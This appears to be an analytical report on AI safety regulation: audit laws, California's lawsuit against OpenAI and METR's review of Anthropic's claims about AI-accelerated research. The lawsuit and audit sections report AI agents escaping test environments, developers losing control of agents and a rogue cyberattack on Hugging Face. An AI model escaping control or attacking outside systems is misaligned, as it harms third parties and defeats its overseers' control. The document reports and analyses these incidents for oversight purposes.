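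If xAI had been required to undergo an audit, an auditor would have examined those hidden steps. The auditor could have asked for the test records, checked the scores and found out whether the company ran every test it described. The cyber results would still have passed, because Illinois's audit measures a developer against its own protocols, and xAI's final protocols contained no threshold for Grok 4 to cross.

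Only the FRONTIER Act goes further. The bill would require an independent organisation to decide whether a company's safety protocols are rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The auditor could then reject a framework that has no thresholds. Judging whether protocols are rigorous enough is also much harder than checking whether a company kept its word.

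Yearly audits can also come too late. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 between September and November 2026. A yearly auditor could examine all three only after customers had started using at least two of them, unless the visit fell in September.

### Whether a common duty removes the advantage of testing less

In the race game, a large enough penalty makes full testing the better choice for both developers. The state laws cover nearly all the large American developers, so none of them loses customers to another just by complying. But these laws require each company to keep its own promises. A developer that promises ten days of expert testing and does six has broken the law, while a rival that promises "appropriate" testing and does two probably hasn't. A company can therefore save time by writing a vaguer framework, and a lawyer might well advise it to do so.

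The fines are also small. The highest penalty in Illinois is $3 million, which a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every half hour. Suppose the developer gains $20 million by releasing a model two weeks early, and the authorities discover one shortened test in four. The penalty would have to exceed $80 million to make the shortcut unprofitable on average. Even if a perfect audit caught every shortened test, a $3 million fine would leave the developer $17 million ahead. A court could count several violations, and bad publicity may cost more than the fine, but a legislature shouldn't have to rely on either. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $1.5 billion for this developer, which is more than enough even if the authorities discover only one shortened test in four.

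These laws don't cover every developer. A company with $490 million in revenue is exempt from most of SB 53, however capable its model is. The California Legislature wrote that models from smaller companies may one day need further legislation. SB 53's definitions don't depend on where a developer is based, but California would struggle to collect a fine from a foreign company with no assets or customers in the state, and anyone can download an open-weight model from abroad. If a company outside these laws tests less and takes customers from those that comply, the compliant companies will again face pressure to test less.

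Audits also depend on having enough auditors. Apollo Research has assigned six people for four months, or two person-years of work, to a single question at OpenAI. If each of the Accord's six signatories needed that much work on each of five questions every year, the audits would require about 60 full-time specialists, not counting repeat checks.

A shortage of auditors makes it tempting to approve weak ones, while a surplus lets developers shop around for a lenient one. Illinois lets each developer hire its own auditor, an arrangement similar to the one that produced false pollution reports in Gujarat. The FRONTIER Act tries to address this with licences. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has promoted this model, praises the bill for licensing competing verifiers and letting the government revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". The threat of losing a licence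 should deter carelessness about common failures, such as agents that leave their test environment. It is a much weaker deterrent for catastrophes, because a lenient verifier could keep its licence for years until the first one happened. The government would need to recheck a sample of the verifiers' work, and preferably also decide which verifier audits each developer.

A duty to publish that applies to every developer can remove the advantage of publishing late or not at all, because anyone can see when a developer does so. Developers will still benefit from rushing tests until someone checks the tests and the fine is larger than the gain.

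### The case against mandatory audits

A test written into law goes out of date. A law that had required ExploitBench would now require a test on which Astra scores 100%. Opponents of mandates make this argument, and Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive and a supporter of independent verification, likewise says that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work". None of the laws in the table names a test, however, so this is an argument about how to write a mandate, not whether to have one.

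Another objection is that compliance costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If an audit costs $5 million, that is 1% of revenue for a company just above California's $500 million line and 0.01% for one with $50 billion. Large companies can also afford lawyers for every state and are heard when governments draft the rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that smaller labs were unhappy with rules they could not read. Revenue thresholds protect the smallest companies, and the three state laws are similar enough to keep down the cost of complying with all of them.

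Many critics would prefer a single national law. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a June bill that combined twice-yearly audits of the leading developers with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. House Democrats rejected it within hours. A national audit could well be stricter than Illinois's, but if Congress blocked the state laws first and then weakened the audit, developers would face less scrutiny than they do now.

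The objection that evaluation science is immature is harder to answer. If nobody can yet measure catastrophic risk well, an official verdict that a company's risk is acceptable could reassure people without good reason, and the company could cite it after an accident. This is a serious problem for the judgement that the FRONTIER Act requires of verifiers, but much less of one for Illinois's audit, since an auditor doesn't need mature science to check whether a company ran the tests it described or whether its monitors were switched on. Legislators could require that kind of audit now and require auditors to state the uncertainty in any opinion they give on the risk itself.

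The White House has chosen to hold off on legislation. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump described the approach as corporate "self-policing", although the Accord says it may later make sense to turn its steps into law. OpenAI now supports the audits in the FRONTIER Act, but not the whole bill. This is its first endorsement of a federal audit mandate.

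### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls it the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks.

OpenAI and METR have both published accounts of the attack, so the attack itself is not in dispute, but the rest is allegation. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* claims that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, broke its own internal policies, and misled the public about its safeguards. It also states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues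 OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the company reported these cases itself, that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. These may count in its favour when a judge considers what it should do now, but they don't answer the claim that its earlier statements were misleading.

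The complaint's caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance but does not mention SB 53, which might have been difficult to apply to the attack itself. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the attack killed or injured nobody and presumably caused far less than $1 billion in damage. It would therefore qualify only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour. Lawyers could dispute whether a hacking test that went wrong fits that description.

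California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Each of the two named OpenAI entities would owe $200,000 if a court counted 80 incidents, or $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled users. The other remedies may matter more. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the suit would force the company to set up monitoring and secure test environments.

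Bonta is trying to prove that OpenAI did not do what it promised, which is what a compliance audit checks. He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. An auditor with a legal right to the logs could have checked this before July. Bonta filed his suit four months after the attack, and OpenAI has kept releasing models in the meantime.

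## One claim followed through all three tiers

Anthropic claims that AI has not yet caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI development. The claim matters because if AI speeds up AI research enough, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has built tests or safeguards for them. A state attorney general can test a developer's statements in court, but most readers have only what the developer, the makers of shared measures and outside evaluators publish. All three have produced evidence on this claim.

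### What Anthropic claimed

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) explains that the comparison is with how fast the work would go without AI. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low". But *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that the company was less confident in that rating than before, because models had outgrown its best task-based tests.

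Five weeks later, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic again found no sustained doubling. thezvi gives the card's estimate as a speedup of at least 1.5 times. That lower bound doesn't rule out a doubling, so a reader would also need the upper end of the estimate to check the claim.

"Pace" can mean how much each employee gets done, how fast research advances, or how much each new model improves on the last, and AI need not change all three by the same amount. If AI makes half of the research work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the research as a whole goes only 1.85 times as fast (1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12)). The unchanged half might consist of waiting for experiments to run or deciding which results to believe.

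As with new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic has updated its threshold for the automation of AI research since its February report. That report reached a different conclusion, that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

### The developer's own evidence

Anthropic has published or shared several internal measures of how much AI helps its staff:

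| Measure | Result | Why it doesn't give the pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2021–2025 level | Counts quantity, not quality |
| Speed of training code after a model has improved it, April 2026 | About 52 times the original | Covers one narrow task |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity with the best internal model, autumn 2026 | About 12 times | Relies on informal polls and interviews |
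| Share of AI research that Claude "leads", August 2026 | 26% | Gives a share of the work, not a speed |

Taken at face value, most of these figures would put Anthropic far past a doubling. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware points out that the coding figures are self-reported and unaudited, and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public. It isn't clear which way the filing would bias the figures, because investors may like to hear that research is speeding up, but crossing a safety threshold brings scrutiny and could cause delay.

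The 26% comes from an index that Anthropic introduced in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. Claude's share had been under 1% in February. Humans still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so a model that overrates AI contributions would inflate the index.

Even an accurate 26% would not settle the claim. If human time were the only limit on research, and Claude's share of the work took none of it, the staff could finish everything in 74% of the time, a speedup of 1.35 times. Claude would have to lead half of the work to double the pace this way. Claude also helps with the work that people lead, so the true speedup could be larger, but the index doesn't measure that help. The index is more useful as a warning that the situation is changing quickly, and that a verdict based on July's models may be out of date by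 October.

#### What staff surveys can show

The twelvefold figure comes from Slack polls and interviews that METR reviewed, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Staff had reported a gain about half as large a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5.

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 trial, METR took real tasks from 16 experienced programmers and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. IBM's Japanese-language article *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* reports that the programmers took 19% longer with AI but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than current models, so the trial is no guide to how much AI helps today. But it does show that experienced programmers can be wrong even about whether AI speeds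 them up or slows them down.

The question is also hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers an earlier estimate of a fourfold gain. Taken literally, the estimate means that AI helps Anthropic as much as if every technical employee did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The piece calls a gain that large very unlikely. An employee who answers "four times" may only mean that some coding tasks now take a quarter of the time.

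METR (2026) calls surveys a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence, since they are cheap to run and can address questions that can't be studied any other way. A jump from six to twelve on the same survey is some evidence that the newer model helps more, even if both numbers are much too high.

### What shared measures can add

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch uses the pattern of scores to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty. This allows comparisons between models that were tested on different benchmarks, and keeps the scale usable after the easier benchmarks have stopped separating the best models.

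Epoch finds that the industry's best score has been rising by a steady 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. This gives Anthropic only limited support, because the index tracks the best models from any company, and a doubling of the pace of research at one leading developer might not show up in it. Suppose one developer's models gained 8 points in one year and 15 in the next, while a rival's gained 15 in both and stayed ahead. The industry's best score would rise at a constant rate even though the first developer had nearly doubled its pace.

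The index also measures results, which depend on more than the speed of research. A company could run experiments twice as fast and gain no more points a year if each point had become twice as hard to gain. It could also gain more points without speeding up its research, by training with more computing power.

Outsiders can only score models they can use. According to thezvi, a single jump with Mythos and otherwise steady progress fits Anthropic's public models, but not once the company's unreleased models are included. METR's results cover three of these unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Shared benchmarks therefore can't confirm or refute Anthropic's claim. They can only rule out a speedup so large, and shared by so many companies, that the best public scores would have started rising faster.

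### METR's reviews of the risk reports

METR published its first review, of the February report, on 8 May 2026. The review comes in two versions because Anthropic planned to revise the report after seeing METR's criticism. METR recommends the original version, which covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it.

In that version, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. The staff survey had too few participants, coarse answer options and poor framing, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of a large speed-up in research before AI could automate it fully. The August claim is about the size of that speed-up.

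METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. A headline saying that METR "agreed with Anthropic" would have been accurate but would have left out the most important finding, that the company's argument didn't work.

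METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* accounts for changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. METR had also seen non-public material, including an internal review of the report and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster research. Each version has an appendix on how the two differ, so readers can see which criticisms METR changed in response to Anthropic's revisions.

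METR reviewed the August report in November and agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time" (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). The two judgements are compatible because a model can cross an early warning threshold without yet being dangerous.

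*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with a less certain private version that METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

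METR is right about this. The public sentence wasn't false, since it matched Anthropic's best estimate. But a reader would have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean that a meaningful gap remained, and the actual gap of 0.03 is far smaller than any plausible measurement error. Only an evaluator with the private version could have seen how small the gap was.

### METR's independent assessment

METR also ran its own investigation at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR held about 15 interviews and examined data on internal benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

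METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. Most but not all of the people on the project accepted the central estimate.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which includes its unreleased models. Since October 2025 their scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a 40% chance that the growth rate has more than doubled.

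That interval leaves out some sources of uncertainty, and METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of method. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. One possible explanation is that Anthropic understated its earlier scores, which would make the recent rise look too steep and weaken the finding considerably. Another is that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are, which would leave the finding mostly intact.

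METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, although extra compute is the usual way to get better models. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Staff said AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people and cannot yet make the most important contributions on its own.

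METR lists reasons it could be wrong in either direction. Well-specified tasks are easy to grade automatically, and Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR cautions that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. Anthropic's early progress may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look fast. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated how much a model's practical effects grew.

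#### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a wider right than it has under the embedding arrangement it announced in October. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching those conclusions. The removed material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts.

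Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could give rivals a roadmap, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against its policy.

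This is a good reason to hide how the speedup works, but a weaker reason to hide estimates of its size, unless those would reveal the method. Both safety and business reasons apply to the same pages, so outsiders can't tell how often Anthropic removed something mainly for safety and how often mainly to protect its business. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. Anthropic could reduce that reliance without telling its rivals anything by letting a second evaluator read all 100 pages and publish only whether it agrees with METR and, if not, why.

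Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on that question. The check has little bearing on how fast research is moving, but it would have shown whether safety work was keeping up.

### Whether the claim is true

METR's central estimate is a doubling of the pace from all causes, whereas Anthropic's threshold is a doubling caused by AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone raised it to 1.8. Anthropic's claim would then still be true, though only just. With the same 80% share, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.24 under METR's low figure of 1.3, and to 2.6 under its high figure of 3.

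Adjusting for the comparison period raises the estimate instead. METR compares today's pace with that of 2024 and 2025, when Anthropic's staff already had some help from AI, but the August claim compares it with work done without AI. If AI was already making research 10% faster in 2024 and 2025, the speedup of 1.8 becomes 1.98.

The word "sustained" makes the claim harder to judge, because AI may have caused a doubling only in the last few months, if at all. Much of the increase in late 2025 had other causes, and AI's share has grown since. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold, based on her reading of the assessment and the company's policy. METR's own review called this only "plausible", but that judgement was about July.

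On this evidence, Anthropic's claim was defensible for July and is about as likely to be false as true for October. For CB-1, Anthropic treats the threshold as passed when it can't be sure. Doing the same here would work better than trying again to decide whether the figure is 1.9 or 2.1.

### Counting shared evidence once

A claim looks much stronger when the developer, a shared index and an outside evaluator all support it, though how much stronger depends on whether they used the same data.

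Suppose a reader starts with even odds that a claim is true and then sees three findings, each three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the findings are independent, the ratios multiply and the odds become 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%.

Now suppose the second and third findings mostly reuse the first one's data. If those data are wrong, the later findings will probably repeat the error, so a second team might support a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 75% of the time. Its finding then multiplies the odds by only 0.9 / 0.75, or 1.2. With two such findings, the odds that the claim is true are 3 × 1.2 × 1.2, or about 4.3 to 1, which is a probability of 81%. The chance that the claim is false has risen from under 4% to 19%, although the reader still sees three findings that support it.

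These ratios are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for Anthropic's claim. But the problem does affect the evidence both for and against the claim. METR's figure of 1.97 comes from Anthropic's private report, its figure of 1.9 from Anthropic's benchmark scores, and its survey results from Anthropic's staff. If Anthropic scored its older models too low, both the company and METR would see an acceleration that never happened. Press coverage adds no further evidence. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* is largely the same article that ETV Bharat ran, and both report METR's results.

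METR's work is still worth more than a recalculation, because METR also questioned staff, examined computing power as an alternative explanation and compared the private report with the public one. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

New data would help more than another analysis of the same scores. An outside team could run fresh tests on saved copies of Anthropic's models from 2024 to 2026, using the same setup for each. Anthropic could also randomly choose some research projects for staff to complete without AI and compare how long they take. This comparison would test the claim almost directly, but a company facing competition is reluctant to slow any of its projects.

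### Questions for any other claim

- What exactly does the claim measure, compared with what, and over which period?
- Has the developer changed the threshold since its last verdict?
- How far is the best estimate from the threshold, and is that distance larger than the measurement error?
- Do the supporting figures measure the thing in the claim, or something that was easier to count?
- Did the evaluator see a fuller version than the public did, and does the wording differ?
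- When the evaluator agreed with the conclusion, did it also accept the developer's argument?
- Which findings use the same data, and who produced those data?
- What did the developer remove, and has anyone other than the evaluator checked it?
- Which newer models has the company started using since the evidence was collected?
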